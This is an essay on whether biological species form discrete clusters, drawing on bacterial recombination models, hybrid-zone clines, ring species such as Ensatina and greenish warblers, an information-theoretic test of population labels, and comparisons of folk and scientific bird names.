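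Bacteria do not mate, but they can replace a stretch of their DNA with the matching stretch from another cell. This process, called homologous recombination, works less well when the two stretches differ. In *Modelling bacterial speciation* (2006), Hanage, Spratt and colleagues simulated bacteria with 140 genes, none of which gave any advantage, to see when clusters would form.

When any two bacteria were equally likely to recombine but rarely did, clusters regularly formed and then broke up or went extinct. When they recombined often, the constant mixing prevented distinct clusters from forming. But distinct clusters emerged even at high rates of recombination when strains were less likely to recombine the more they differed. Recombination then kept the members of each cluster alike without drawing the clusters together.

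In *Mismatch induced speciation in Salmonella*, Falush, Torpdahl and colleagues (2006) ran similar simulations and found that a population splits only once it exceeds a critical size, because a larger population contains more variation. The same is true of Higgs and Derrida's model, presumably for the same reason. Falush and colleagues argue that this process could explain the pattern of divergence in *Salmonella* without natural selection or geographical separation.

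The process can also reinforce a barrier that has another cause. *Fuzzy species among recombinogenic bacteria* gives the example of the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea. Most of its relatives in humans live in the nose and throat, and its ancestors probably did too. Once some of them moved to the genital tract, they would have met and recombined mostly with one another. As their DNA diverged from that of the throat bacteria, recombination between the two groups would have become harder, even when they did meet.

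Measurements of real bacteria fit this account. Olm and colleagues estimated that recombination falls sharply as genomes become less similar and is close to zero at about 95% identity, where the gap begins. This pattern alone does not show whether reduced recombination causes divergence or results from it, because the models imply that the two reinforce each other.

Conrad, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness*, tried to measure how strongly recombination holds a species together. They studied *Salinibacter ruber*, a bacterium from the ponds where people make sea salt. If two genomes are 97% identical overall but share a gene that is nearly identical, one of them has probably copied it recently, erasing differences at about 3% of the gene's positions. Conrad and colleagues added up these erased differences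 and compared the total with the number that mutation would have created in the same time. For many pairs of genomes, recombination had removed three to five times as many differences as mutation had added.

Bacteria of the same group also became more and less common at similar times, which suggests that they live in similar ways. Conrad and colleagues found both patterns in *E. coli* too, and conclude that a shared way of life and frequent recombination often jointly hold bacterial species together.

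### Competition for resources

Darwin explained the gaps between species by arguing that competition drives intermediate forms extinct. Suppose birds eat seeds of different sizes, and each bird competes equally with every other bird whose preferred seed size is within 1 millimetre of its own. Two common types whose preferred sizes differ by 1.2 millimetres do not compete with each other. A type halfway between them competes with both, so it faces about twice as much competition as either of them and will probably decline.

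But this depends on how competition weakens with distance. Suppose instead that it falls off smoothly, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres. Each common type then competes with the middle type at about 49% of full strength, for a total of 0.97. Members of a common type face full competition from their own kind and 6% from the other common type, for a total of 1.06. The middle type faces slightly less competition than the common types, so we would expect it to fill the gap.

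Competition can therefore create gaps, but it does not always. In models of asexual populations, the result is quite sensitive to assumptions of this kind. Clusters form under a wider range of conditions if the organisms reproduce sexually, or if the model includes chance variation in how many offspring each one leaves.

### Asexual organisms

In *More on species part 2* (2011), Coyne argues that nature would be a continuum without the barriers that stop species from interbreeding. One way to test this is to look at organisms that do not interbreed at all. Many dandelions and brambles make seeds without fertilisation, so each seedling is more or less a copy of its mother. In the survey by Rieseberg and colleagues, named species matched clusters significantly less well in asexual groups than in sexual ones. *Novel Approaches for Species Concepts and Delimitation in Polyploids and Hybrids*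 takes groups like these as evidence that discrete clusters can hardly form without sex.

Yet dandelions and brambles are an imperfect test, because many of them descend from hybrids between sexual plants. When two sexual species hybridise, the hybrid usually has to breed with one of the parent species, and within a few generations its descendants look like that species again. An asexual hybrid can copy itself indefinitely, which preserves the intermediate form that sex produced.

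This would explain another result of the survey. Rieseberg and colleagues expected hybridisation to blur species boundaries in plants, but it had no significant effect among species with the same number of chromosome sets. Polyploidy (having extra chromosome sets) did make the match worse. Polyploid hybrids often cannot breed successfully with either parent species, so they too can persist without merging back into either.

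Organisms with little or no sex can still form clusters, as bdelloid rotifers do. The low-recombination bacteria in Hanage and colleagues' model also formed clusters, though no barrier to interbreeding kept them apart. In an asexual population, each individual has one parent, and most family lines eventually die out. Wide gaps may separate the surviving lines simply because their intermediate relatives left no descendants.

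Clusters that arise in this way could be temporary accidents. In Higgs and Derrida's asexual model, the pattern of genetic distances fluctuates greatly over time, even in very large populations. But according to *The role of recombination, niche‐specific gene pools and flexible genomes*, statistical analyses of large samples of bacteria indicate that their clusters evolve independently and are not just products of chance.

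So Coyne's claim seems too strong if applied to all organisms, though he excludes asexual ones from his definition of species. The difficult cases are also rare, at least among seed plants. Botanists have reported seeds produced asexually in only 126 of about 13,000 genera. Rieseberg and colleagues suspect that dandelions and brambles have influenced botanists so much because they are abundant and taxonomists find them fascinating.

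### When clusters stay apart

Most of this evidence fits the idea that clusters stay apart where some process removes intermediates or prevents them from arising. Birds that choose mates of their own kind produce few hybrids. Competition, chance extinction and selection against hybrids can remove intermediates. Where no such process operates, as in brambles, intermediates fill the gaps between clusters.

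Species can stay distinct without complete isolation if intermediates disappear as fast as interbreeding produces them. *Alternative views of biological species* describes how Mallet's work on larch budmoths and *Heliconius* butterflies led him to the view that species can often remain distinguishable while genes continue to flow between them.

However, the idea risks being true by definition. Something must have kept intermediates out of any gap, and a biologist who looks hard enough can usually suggest what it was. The idea is informative only when someone measures the process separately, as Conrad and colleagues did, or uses it to predict which groups will lack gaps. The poor match in asexual plants is a reasonably successful prediction of this kind, but the crossing index only weakly predicted how distinct plant groups were.

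Some organisms fall between the two outcomes. Marttinen and Hanage (2017), in *Speciation trajectories in recombining bacterial species*, modelled pairs of bacterial clusters whose habitats overlap. Depending on how much the habitats overlap, the clusters may separate quickly or stay a fixed distance apart indefinitely. In *Fuzzy species revisited*, Hanage (2013) recalls that he and his colleagues introduced the term "fuzzy species" for bacteria that do not form clear clusters. Their example was the relatives of the gonorrhoea bacterium. Some barriers presumably exist in such groups, but they are too weak to produce a clear gap.

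The soil bacterium *Microcoleus* is probably the hardest case to explain. Stanojković, Skoupý and colleagues (2024), in *The global speciation continuum of the cyanobacterium Microcoleus*, compared 291 genomes and found at least 12 lineages that had separated to varying degrees. *Population and herbarium genomics provide a comprehensive framework*, a later and larger analysis, identified 21 possible species, some with a distinctive form and others that look alike. Geographical distance and natural selection are both driving these lineages apart, but some genes still pass between them. The lineages began to diverge more than 30 million years ago, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain why there are no clear gaps between them. Two microbiologists who set slightly different standards for a species could well count different *Microcoleus* species.

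## What hybrid zones and ring species show about category boundaries

Surveys of clusters compare whole groups, whereas in a hybrid zone biologists can take samples along a path from one group into the other and measure how quickly the first gives way to the second. The result is usually an S-shaped curve called a cline. Far to one side, nearly every copy of a gene is the version typical of population A, and the proportion of that version falls smoothly across the zone until nearly every copy is the version typical of population B.

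How strongly a smooth curve supports the view that categories shade into one another depends on how wide the cline is and what kind of individuals live in the middle of it.

### How a hybrid zone keeps its width

In *What can the Mus musculus musculus/M. m. domesticus hybrid zone tell us*, Baird and Macholán (2012) argue that most hybrid zones reflect a balance between dispersal and selection. Individuals keep moving in from both sides, which on its own would spread the mixture ever wider. If hybrids survive or breed less well than either parent form, selection limits this spread by removing them. Biologists call such a zone a tension zone.

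The simplest model follows one gene with two versions, A and B. Let *p* be the share of copies that are A at position *x*, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the distance between parents and their offspring, measured along a line. Individuals with one copy of each version have a fitness of 1 − *s*, compared with 1 for those with two matching copies. A rare version of the gene nearly always occurs in individuals that also carry the common one, so selection makes A rarer where it is already rare and more common where it is already common. The cline stops changing when dispersal and selection cancel out:

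(*σ*² / 2) × d²*p* / d*x*² + *s* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) = 0

The solution, with the centre of the zone at *x* = 0, is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−4*x* / *w*)), where *w* = √(8*σ*² / *s*)

The width *w* is the distance over which the frequency of A would go from 0% to 100% if it kept changing at its steepest rate. It actually rises from about 12% to 88% over this distance. If *σ* is 1 km and *s* is 0.1, the width is √80 km, or about 9 km. Making selection four times as strong would halve the width, and doubling the distance animals move would double it.

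A narrow zone can form even if hybrids are not weak everywhere. If A does better in the habitat on one side and B in the habitat on the other, the width is about √(3*σ*² / *s*), or 5.5 km with the same numbers. This kind of zone stays where the habitat changes, but a zone that depends on the weakness of hybrids can drift until it reaches a geographical barrier or an area where few animals live. Its position may then be largely an accident, even though the two groups are real.

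Without selection, the cline would keep widening. *Concordant morphological and molecular clines in a contact zone*, a study of common and spined toads in north-west France, gives the width as 2.51*σ*√*t*, where *t* is the number of generations since the two forms met. If *σ* is 1 km, the cline would pass 9 km after 13 generations and reach 79 km after 1,000.

The toads' hybrid zone is about 30 km wide. If toads moved an average of 1 km per generation, unrestricted mixing would have made the zone wider than this in about 400 years, or in only 17 years if they moved 5 km. The zone has probably existed for several thousand years, so something seems to have kept it narrow, presumably selection against hybrids.

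A broader test gives the model moderate support. *Dispersal Predicts Hybrid Zone Widths across Animal Diversity* (McEntee, Burleigh and Singhal, 2020) compared 131 pairs of hybridising animals. It used the genetic distance between the two forms in each pair as a rough stand-in for selection against hybrids, since more distant forms usually produce weaker hybrids. Dispersal and genetic distance together explained about 40% of the variation in hybrid zone width, with dispersal explaining much more than genetic distance.

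This is roughly as expected, because zone width is proportional to dispersal but only to the inverse square root of selection, and the dispersal estimates ranged from 7 metres to 150 km. But genetic distance predicted widths well in reptiles, while in birds the relationship was the opposite of what the model predicts. Genetic distance may be a poor measure of selection in birds, or their hybrid zones may depend on something else.

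The width also affects what observers see. A zone 9 km wide looks like a line on a map of Europe, and a naturalist who samples every 100 km would find two separate groups. Someone who has worked only inside the zone might see a single variable population.

### Why it matters that many traits change together

A single cline is weak evidence for two groups. A species can vary gradually in size from north to south, and in colour from wet places to dry ones, without containing any groups. We would then expect the clines for size and colour to have different centres and widths. However, Baird and Macholán note that in most hybrid zones, clines coincide even for characters with no obvious functional connection.

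The simplest explanation for coincident clines is that two populations diverged in many ways while living apart, then spread until they met, so everything that distinguishes them changes where they met. Coincident clines alone show only that there were once two groups, which may since have begun to merge. They are better evidence of continuing separation if they have stayed narrow for much longer than free mixing would allow.

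For example, two forms of *Ramphocelus* tanagers, a group of tropical American birds, meet in a hybrid zone. *Origin and cross-century dynamics of an avian hybrid zone* reports that the clines for different characters had the same centre and apparently the same width in each of three periods. If the zone is at least 6,000 years old, unrestricted mixing should have made it between 25 km and more than 500 km wide, but the clines are much narrower. The ornithologist Charles Sibley had earlier found so many apparent hybrids that he thought genes were passing freely between the two forms. Evidently, two populations can produce many hybrids in one place without merging.

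Selection can also keep clines together. An immigrant brings a set of genes from its own population, so in the middle of the zone, gene versions from the same population tend to occur together. *Using neutral, selected, and hitchhiker loci to assess connectivity of marine populations* explains that selection on one gene therefore indirectly affects the others, in addition to any direct selection on them. Even a gene with no effect on survival can have a steep cline if it is associated with genes that affect survival.

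These associations are strongest at the centre, where they can produce a sudden step in every cline. Biologists express the strength of the resulting barrier as a distance *B*, the length of unobstructed ground over which the same change would occur. A neutral gene takes about (*B* / *σ*)² generations to cross. If *B* is 50 km and *σ* is 1 km, this is 2,500 generations, but a gene with a 5% advantage would cross in about 53. Two populations can therefore remain distinct in most of their genes while sharing useful new ones almost as if they were a single population.

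The house mouse shows how biologists can connect such a barrier to its cause. Two subspecies reached Europe by different routes, one along the Mediterranean and the other north of the Black Sea. They now meet in a narrow zone running from Denmark and the Baltic coast through central Europe to the Black Sea. In 2004, a study of clines in this zone suggested that part of the X chromosome acts as a barrier. That same year, researchers used laboratory crosses to trace hybrid sterility to the same part of the chromosome.

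Baird and Macholán warn that such inferences require careful sampling. Leaving out a single sampling site from a study of the Czech and Bavarian part of the zone increased some width estimates as much as 84-fold.

### A closely measured zone in California

*Ensatina* salamanders live in the moist woods around California's dry Central Valley. The coastal form, *eschscholtzii*, and the inland form, *klauberi*, meet south of the valley, in southern California. For *Asymmetric reproductive isolation between terminal forms of the salamander ring species*, Devitt, Baird and Moritz (2011) caught 335 salamanders in an area of about 3.5 by 1.75 km on Palomar Mountain. They compared three nuclear genes and one mitochondrial gene, which offspring inherit from their mothers.

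Each gene changed from one form's version to the other's along a gradient, or cline, 718 to 799 metres wide. This is narrow even for salamanders that move at most about 120 metres in a generation. The centres of the three nuclear clines were within 26 metres of one another, and the centre of the mitochondrial cline was about 100 metres further into the coastal form's range.

Only 46 of the salamanders were hybrids, and 22 of these were probably first-generation hybrids, with one parent of each form. Forty-two of the 46 had inland mitochondria. Either inland females mate with coastal males much more often than the reverse, or the offspring of the reverse cross usually die.

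The average share of A genes at the centre of a zone does not show what kind of individuals live there. If the share is one half, half the salamanders could be pure A and half pure B, or every one could be a thorough mixture. Biologists distinguish these cases by measuring linkage disequilibrium. Suppose half of all copies are A at each of two genes. If the genes are thoroughly mixed, A at one will occur with A at the other a quarter of the time. In an even mixture of pure A and pure B individuals, the two will occur together half the time. The linkage disequilibrium in that population is the difference, 0.25, which is the largest value possible.

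On Palomar Mountain, linkage disequilibrium reached about 0.15, so the zone is much closer to two groups living side by side than a smooth cline would suggest.

A different pair of *Ensatina* forms hybridises in the Sierra Nevada, where the clines are between 730 and 2,000 metres wide. Hybrids are abundant there too, but few, if any, are first-generation. Researchers estimated selection against hybridisation in this zone at 46–75%, compared with 17–22% for fire-bellied and yellow-bellied toads in Europe. Devitt and colleagues did not estimate it for Palomar Mountain, because the standard model assumes that the zone is stable and that genes cross equally in both directions.

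### Where two forms of greenish warbler blend

Hybridisation sometimes undoes a separation between populations. Some stickleback populations have merged completely, and greenish warblers in the western Himalaya seem to be partway through merging. The western and southern forms probably diverged while living apart. Irwin and colleagues found that where the two now meet, along the Chenab River, one changes gradually into the other over about 200 km.

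Researchers compared long stretches of chromosome that birds tend to inherit as a block. Each block came in four to six clearly different versions, and the researchers could identify which versions each bird carried on 12 chromosomes. In the Himalayan zone, many birds had a western version of one block and a southern version of another. None had one western and one southern copy of every block, as a first-generation hybrid between pure parents would. The birds there are the product of many generations of interbreeding.

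The blocks remain discrete in this zone even though the birds form a continuum. A biologist could be confident about where each block came from and still have no good reason to call a particular bird western or southern.

Weak selection could maintain a zone 200 km wide. If warblers typically moved 10 km per generation, hybrids would need to be only 2% less fit under the tension-zone formula. It is unclear whether hybrids have any such disadvantage, and without one the blending should continue to spread. For now, all the birds sampled in Nepal have only southern versions of the blocks, while those sampled in western Siberia have only western ones.

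In central Siberia, where the western and eastern forms meet and almost never interbreed, 34 of 69 eastern birds carried the western version of one to three of the same blocks, while no western bird carried an eastern version. Genes are therefore still passing from the western form to the eastern, though Irwin and colleagues regard the two as separate species. The western blocks are on different chromosomes in different birds, so an eastern bird that has one is not noticeably intermediate.

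### Why "same species as" fails in a ring

The greenish warbler became famous because its ring of populations contains both gradual and sharp boundaries. Genes can pass between the two Siberian forms by the long southern route, but they rarely pass directly.

This causes a logical problem for anyone who defines species by interbreeding. If a classification puts each organism in exactly one group, belonging to the same group has to be transitive. If A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A must belong with C. But A may be able to interbreed with B, and B with C, even if A and C can't interbreed.

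Suppose five populations, A to E, live in a row, and every pair can interbreed except A and E. Biologists could count all populations joined by a chain of interbreeding as one species, which would put A and E in the same species even though they cannot interbreed. If they instead required every pair within a species to be able to interbreed, they would have to split the row between two neighbours. Any of the four possible splits would satisfy this rule, but each would separate two populations that can interbreed.

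A row of five populations can be divided in two at four places, and a row of 100 at 99. Two neighbouring cuts give classifications that differ over only one population. A ring could therefore provide the near-copies that are rare according to the discreteness claim, at least if learners divide it in two.

Coyne makes a similar point with dogs in *There are no ring species* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014). A Chihuahua and a Great Dane cannot produce puppies together, but each can breed with dogs nearer its own size. If every breed lived in one kennel, their descendants would eventually be mongrels with both Chihuahua and Great Dane ancestors. Whether the two breeds belong in the same category depends on whether one considers a single mating or many generations.

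The problem does not require a ring, because distant populations in a straight line might also be unable to interbreed. But in a ring the end populations meet naturally, so biologists don't have to guess whether they would interbreed, as they do when the ends of a line never meet.

### What became of the ring species

Coyne counts a group of populations as a ring species only if they spread around a barrier and diverged without ever being geographically separated, so that genes continued to pass along the whole chain until the ends became isolated. He concludes that no known case qualifies.

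*Ensatina* was the textbook example of a ring species. In the traditional account, the salamanders spread south from northern California or Oregon on both sides of the Central Valley and met again as two species. But genetic studies found sharp breaks between some neighbouring populations, which suggests they were once separated. Geological evidence also makes it unlikely that two unbroken forest corridors lasted for the five to ten million years the process is supposed to have taken.

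The two forms at the ends of the *Ensatina* ring are not completely isolated either. They meet in four places. A survey of proteins found no hybrids at the southernmost one, but Devitt and colleagues found many more hybrids on Palomar Mountain than earlier work had suggested. Whether the two forms interbreed therefore depends on the mountain. Along the sides of the valley, transitions are broad between similar populations and abrupt between subspecies that differ in ecology.

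Herring gulls and their relatives were another well-known case because they seemed to form a ring around the Arctic. Coyne reports that genetic studies made it very unlikely that the ring had ever been continuous.

This left the greenish warbler, which Coyne and Orr had described as perhaps the one good example of a ring species. Earlier research had suggested that warblers spread north around both sides of the Tibetan Plateau while their songs became more complex in different ways. When the two populations met in Siberia, neither responded to the other's song. But in 2014, Miguel Alcaide and colleagues examined more than 2,000 sites in the genomes of 95 birds and found four genetic clusters around the ring. An especially sharp change in the Himalayan zone indicated an earlier separation. They also found signs of hybridisation in Siberia.

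Coyne took the hybrids to mean that the end forms were not behaving as full species. The 2014 research group, led by Irwin, still considers them separate species because so few hybrids occur. The later data support Irwin on this point, since recent hybrids were very rare in the larger Siberian sample. But Coyne and Irwin also disagree about how much gene flow can occur between separate species, and more samples cannot settle that.

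We should expect unbroken rings to be hard to find. Populations generally have to diverge for millions of years before their hybrids lose all fitness, and the climate has repeatedly shifted the ranges of plants and animals during that time. Suppose a chain of populations has a 90% chance of getting through any 100,000 years without a break. Its chance of remaining unbroken is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, over two million years and about 0.5% over five million.

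Kuchta and Wake (2016), in *Wherefore and Whither the Ring Species?*, agree that nobody has found an ideal ring species but think biologists have made the criteria too strict. In their view, a ring species needs a history that produced a ring-shaped distribution, a single boundary with reproductive isolation, and neighbouring populations that intergrade everywhere else in the ring. They argue that such cases still show that species form gradually, as Darwin thought, whether taxonomists recognise one species or several.

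The two sides are partly answering different questions. Coyne asks whether a population can split while genes continue to flow throughout it, so past breaks in that flow matter a great deal. The logical problem, that "can interbreed with" is not transitive, depends only on which populations interbreed now, so it remains even if two neighbours once lived apart and later resumed interbreeding. I think Kuchta and Wake have the better case on this narrower question.

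Past breaks affect how arbitrary a classification is. Alcaide's four clusters suggest that some cuts around the warbler ring are more natural than others, because the birds change much more over a short distance in some places. Few observers would put a boundary in the middle of a cluster if a sharp transition were nearby, though they might still disagree about which of the few sharp transitions to use.

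The eastern side of the ring is less certain. The range has a gap in China, probably due to recent deforestation. Irwin and colleagues included three birds from a newly discovered population near Beijing, within the gap. These birds resembled the eastern Siberian form but had some blocks typical of central China, which is consistent with continuing gene flow. The sample is small, though, and genes could also have reached Beijing before the forests disappeared.

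### Is the population label a natural latent?

We can apply Wentworth and Lorell's proposed test for concepts to hybrid zones. The test requires a variable to account for everything two parts of the data share, and to be possible to determine from either part alone. The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation is not theirs.

In a hypothetical example, a bird's genome has two halves with 20 markers each. Every marker is either type A or type B, and for simplicity, each bird has only one copy of each marker.

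Suppose the birds come from two equally common, isolated populations. Each marker has a 90% chance of being type A in population A and a 10% chance in population B. Within each population the markers are independent, so someone who knows which population a bird comes from learns nothing about one half of its genome by examining the other. The population label therefore accounts for all of the correlation between the two halves.

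One half of the markers almost always reveals the label. If *k* of the 20 markers in that half are type A, the odds that the bird comes from population A are 9^(2*k* − 20) to 1. With 14 type A markers, they are about 43 million to 1. Only a bird with exactly ten markers of each type gives no indication, and about six birds in a million are like this. Averaged over all birds, one half leaves about 0.000012 bits of uncertainty about the label, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. A biologist using one half would misidentify about one bird in 250,000, so the label is almost exactly a natural latent.

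Now suppose the two populations have merged into a hybrid swarm. Each bird's hybrid index, the share of its ancestry that comes from population A, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the original populations always differed at every marker, so a bird with a hybrid index of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being type A at each one.

The closest equivalent of the old label is whether a bird has more than half A ancestry. If a bird has *k* type A markers in one half of its genome, the chance that it has more than half A ancestry is the same as the chance of getting at most *k* heads in 21 flips of a fair coin. All 21 values of *k* are equally common in the swarm, so the overall uncertainty is the simple average of the uncertainty at each value, about 0.28 bits.

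The larger failure is that the label no longer explains what the two halves of a bird's genome share. Even when we know the label, the number of type A markers in the first half still helps us predict the number in the second. Suppose two birds are both labeled A because more than half their ancestry is A. If one has 11 type A markers in the first half of its genome, we should expect about 12 in the second half. If the other has 20 in the first half, we should expect about 19 in the second.

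| | Two isolated populations | Hybrid swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the label after seeing one half | 0.000012 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Information the two halves share | 1 bit | 1.2 bits |
| Shared information left once the label is known | 0 bits | 0.56 bits |

With more data, the label would be easier to infer from the markers but a worse summary of what the two halves share. With 2,000 markers in each half, one half would leave only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about which side of the line a bird is on. But the halves would share much more information, and the label would leave about 3.4 bits of it unexplained.

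The hybrid index explains what the halves share. Once we know that a bird's index is 0.7, we expect 14 type A markers in each half, whatever the other half contains. A half with 20 markers lets us estimate the index to within about 0.09, and a half with 2,000 lets us estimate it to within about 0.009. With enough markers, the index is approximately a natural latent. The same mathematics applies to a coin of unknown bias. The bias explains the relation between two batches of flips, but which side came up more often does not.

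### How far the example applies to real zones

Real birds have two copies of most genes, and this matters when there are many recent hybrids. A first-generation hybrid has one A copy and one B copy at every marker. A later hybrid with the same index of 0.5 might have two A copies at some markers and two B copies at others. If every marker in one half of a genome has one copy of each type, the markers in the other half probably do too, even after we take the index into account.

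A second variable, the share of markers with one copy of each type, would explain this. It would be useful on Palomar Mountain, where nearly half the hybrids were first-generation. Neighbouring markers on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so 20 markers in one block would give much less information than 20 independent ones.

The best summary also depends on where a naturalist samples. About 86% of the salamanders sampled on Palomar Mountain were not hybrids, so the two labels explain most of what different parts of their genomes share. The labels would explain less in a sample taken only from the centre of the zone. Learners may need to agree on a sampling area, as well as on how to divide the world into parts, before they can expect to agree on a concept.

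Central Siberia is close to the example with two isolated populations, and the Himalayan zone is closer to the swarm. Around the whole ring, the single measure that captures the most genetic variation changes with a bird's position, either fairly steadily or in steps. Position therefore summarizes genetic variation better than dividing the birds into "western" and "eastern", even though that division works very well in Siberia.

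Geographic position does not explain all the genetic variation either. One version of a block on chromosome 4A is common in the east and in the north-western Himalaya but absent in between. Irwin and colleagues think natural selection helped it spread. A learner that relied mainly on that block would group the birds quite differently.

### What this means for the rival views

The results are compatible with Wentworth's claim that concepts are separate, but they change which concepts we should expect. The natural concept is a category with two values in the isolated populations and a quantity, like the temperature of a gear, in the swarm. A learner who tracks the hybrid index does not need a category of "A birds".

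Near-copies of a category, which draw its boundary in slightly different places, are a problem mainly for learners who insist on categorizing. In the swarm, one naturalist could require at least 50% A ancestry and another at least 55%, and they would disagree about one bird in 20. In the isolated populations, two naturalists with comparable rules, requiring at least 21 or at least 23 type A markers out of 40, would disagree about fewer than one bird in 100 million. So many near-copies of a category may be a sign that a better, continuous concept is available.

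Mallet argues that there are pairs of populations at every stage between a hybrid swarm and two isolated groups, which partly supports the view that categories shade into one another. The two-way label is unlikely to stop being a good summary at one natural point. For pairs in between, learners might reasonably use the label, the hybrid index or both.

However, the label still works for isolated populations that have only just begun to diverge, given enough markers. Suppose each marker had a 70% chance of being type A in one population and a 30% chance in the other. Twenty markers would leave about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which population a bird came from. Two hundred would leave less than a ten-millionth of a bit, and the label would still explain everything the halves shared. In a swarm, by contrast, mixed ancestry makes the label a poor summary however much data there is.

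Someone who holds the mechanism view would also look at mixing. In the tension-zone model, dispersal and selection against hybrids determine how much of a landscape mixed individuals occupy, though the model doesn't specify how strong selection must be for the two forms to count as separate species. Purposes still matter where the mechanism leaves a choice. A conservation law that protects only one form needs a cut-off even in a hybrid swarm, and lawmakers could set it at 50% or 55% ancestry, but a biologist who only wants to predict a bird's genes doesn't need one.

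## Whether people classifying organisms independently draw the same lines

Villagers in New Guinea and zoologists in Europe learned about birds separately and for different reasons, so comparing their categories is a kind of natural experiment on the discreteness claim. The claim predicts that learners who study the same world will rarely end up with concepts that are almost, but not exactly, the same.

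Two people's categories can differ in how finely they divide animals or in where a boundary runs. Someone who calls every duck a duck has coarser categories than someone who separates mallards from teal, but the finer categories fit inside the coarser one. If one person's "duck" includes grebes but not mergansers, and another's includes mergansers but not grebes, neither category fits inside the other. Defenders of the discreteness claim already accept that some people, such as those who live with snow, have finer concepts than others. Categories that overlap without one fitting inside the other are harder for them to explain, especially when the two are nearly the same.

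### Folk names and zoologists' species

Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea in 1928. He gave guns to local hunters and wrote down their name for every bird they shot. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that he had collected 137 species there and that the hunters had 136 names for them. Only two species, both small green warblers, shared a name. He did not mention any species to which the hunters gave more than one name.

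In the 1960s Jared Diamond found much the same among the Fore, another New Guinea people. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) describes the match between the Fore's lowest-level categories of vertebrates and zoologists' species as nearly perfect.

Opinion about plants has changed more. Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven studied plant names in Tenejapa, a community of Tzeltal-speaking Maya in southern Mexico, and eventually recorded 720 categories. In 1966 they concluded that folk and scientific categories need not correspond. They thought biologists try to consider all the available data, whereas folk categories serve particular needs, such as finding food. But *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (Hunn, 1975) reports that by 1974 Berlin had come to think the two kinds of classification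 were fundamentally alike.

Hunn spent nine months recording animal names in the same community. He measured how much the folk categories differed from zoological ones on a scale from 0, where every folk category exactly matches a scientific group, to 1, where the two systems differ as much as possible. Mammals scored 0.07, and birds seemed likely to score lower.

Small invertebrates matched less well. The categories with the most subdivisions were worms, flies, spiders, and butterflies and moths, and each covered a very mixed set of animals. People distinguished 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only eight kinds of butterflies and moths. Some boundaries also differed. The Tzeltal category for rats and mice includes shrews, which are not rodents, although people knew that shrews were unusual because they eat meat.

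Hunn's informants often disagreed, though for the robins, at least, most of the disagreement was over how finely to divide them. Everyone recognised at least two kinds of robin and some people named three or four, but nobody named all five species that Hunn recorded. He credited the community with all five by imagining an "omniscient informant" who had been everywhere and paid as much attention as the most observant person. This is a reasonable way to describe shared knowledge, but it probably makes the match with zoology look better than it would for any one person.

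### Is the match an artefact?

People in these studies may agree because they all have human eyes and ears and so notice the same things. Wilson and Kemp tested this with everyday bird names, at about the level of "pigeon" or "duck", in three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa from northern Australia, Tlingit from Alaska and Zapotec from southern Mexico. A category counted as a perfect match if it contained exactly the local species in some scientific group, whether that group was a species, genus, family or order. A single name for all the local hummingbirds would match, for example, because hummingbirds form one family. The test therefore measures only where people's boundaries fall, regardless of how finely they divide the birds.

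Of the Anindilyakwa categories, 71% perfectly matched a 1974 scientific checklist, as did 88% of the Tlingit categories and 75% of the Zapotec ones. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because a category that contains only one species matches automatically. The Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija* did not match. It includes two kites, along with the little eagle and the black falcon, but leaves out the brown falcon. Zoologists put the two falcons in the same genus and the kites and eagle in a different family.

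Wilson and Kemp then tried to predict whether any two birds would share a name. In all three languages, the 1974 checklist, which relied mainly on visible traits and behaviour, predicted this better than either the 2023 edition or a family tree of birds. Adding body measurements, such as beak length and weight, improved the predictions further. Wilson and Kemp conclude that folk and scientific categories match partly because traditional zoologists relied on the same senses as everyone else.

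This seems right about larger groups, such as hawks. The study is weaker evidence about the lines between species, because it takes scientists' species as its units and examines how people group them. The two editions of the checklist also matched whole categories about equally well. In Anindilyakwa, five categories fitted the older edition better, four the newer one, and 68 fitted both equally well.

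There is also some evidence that people can find a boundary before scientists do. The Iban people of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of marang tree. Western botanists did not separate them until a recent genetic study, which did not depend on how the trees look. Trained networks offer another test because they do not have to share our senses.

Zoologists and their informants may also influence each other. Mayr would send his hunters out for more of a particular bird, which gave them a reason to use names that he could match to species. But in *A Tenderfoot Explorer in New Guinea*, his account of the expedition, he wrote that the hunters distinguished some similar species that certain systematists had confused. The hunters are unlikely to have learned those distinctions from zoologists. This is still one collector's impression, and a stronger test would have someone who did not know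 the scientific names record the local ones.

People might also name only the animals that are useful or easy to see, which would leave the difficult cases out of the comparison. Usefulness explains little of the Tzeltal data. Hunn recorded 158 bird categories among the Tzeltal, who lived mainly by farming, and most of these categories had no known cultural importance.

*Birds and Words* (Abbott and Kemp, 2020) compared birds' size and frequency with how they are named in the Zapotec data, where 153 species fall into 68 everyday categories. Larger birds tended to share a name with fewer other species, but size accounted for only about 10% of the variation, and how often birdwatchers reported a species accounted for about 0.5%. Species reported more often were more likely to have a name at all, although the reports came from the whole state of Oaxaca, so some of the unnamed species may rarely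 visit the village.

The size and frequency of birds seem to affect mainly how finely people divide them. Zapotec speakers use one name for fourteen species of hummingbird, which they divide into four more specific kinds. A villager and an ornithologist would agree on which birds are hummingbirds but disagree on how many kinds there are.

Each of these comparisons covers a single area, where both Coyne and Mallet would expect species to be easy to tell apart. We can't use folk classifications to test whether people would agree about a species' whole range, because villagers don't need to classify birds on another continent.

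### What the world bird lists disagreed about

Until recently, ornithologists maintained four main lists of the world's birds, which were the BirdLife International, Clements, Howard and Moore, and International Ornithological Congress (IOC) lists. Their compilers could read the same research, so agreement between the lists is weaker evidence that people independently draw the same lines than agreement between Mayr and his hunters.

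McClure, Lepage and colleagues (2020), in *Towards reconciliation of the four world bird lists*, compared how the lists classified raptors, including owls. They checked whether each name covered the same birds in every list, not just whether the names matched. Howard and Moore had the fewest raptor species, at 528, and the IOC had the most, at 580. Owls accounted for 67% of the disagreements, and Indonesia had more disputed species than any other country, with 169. One likely reason is that Indonesia has thousands of islands, and populations on different islands may never meet.

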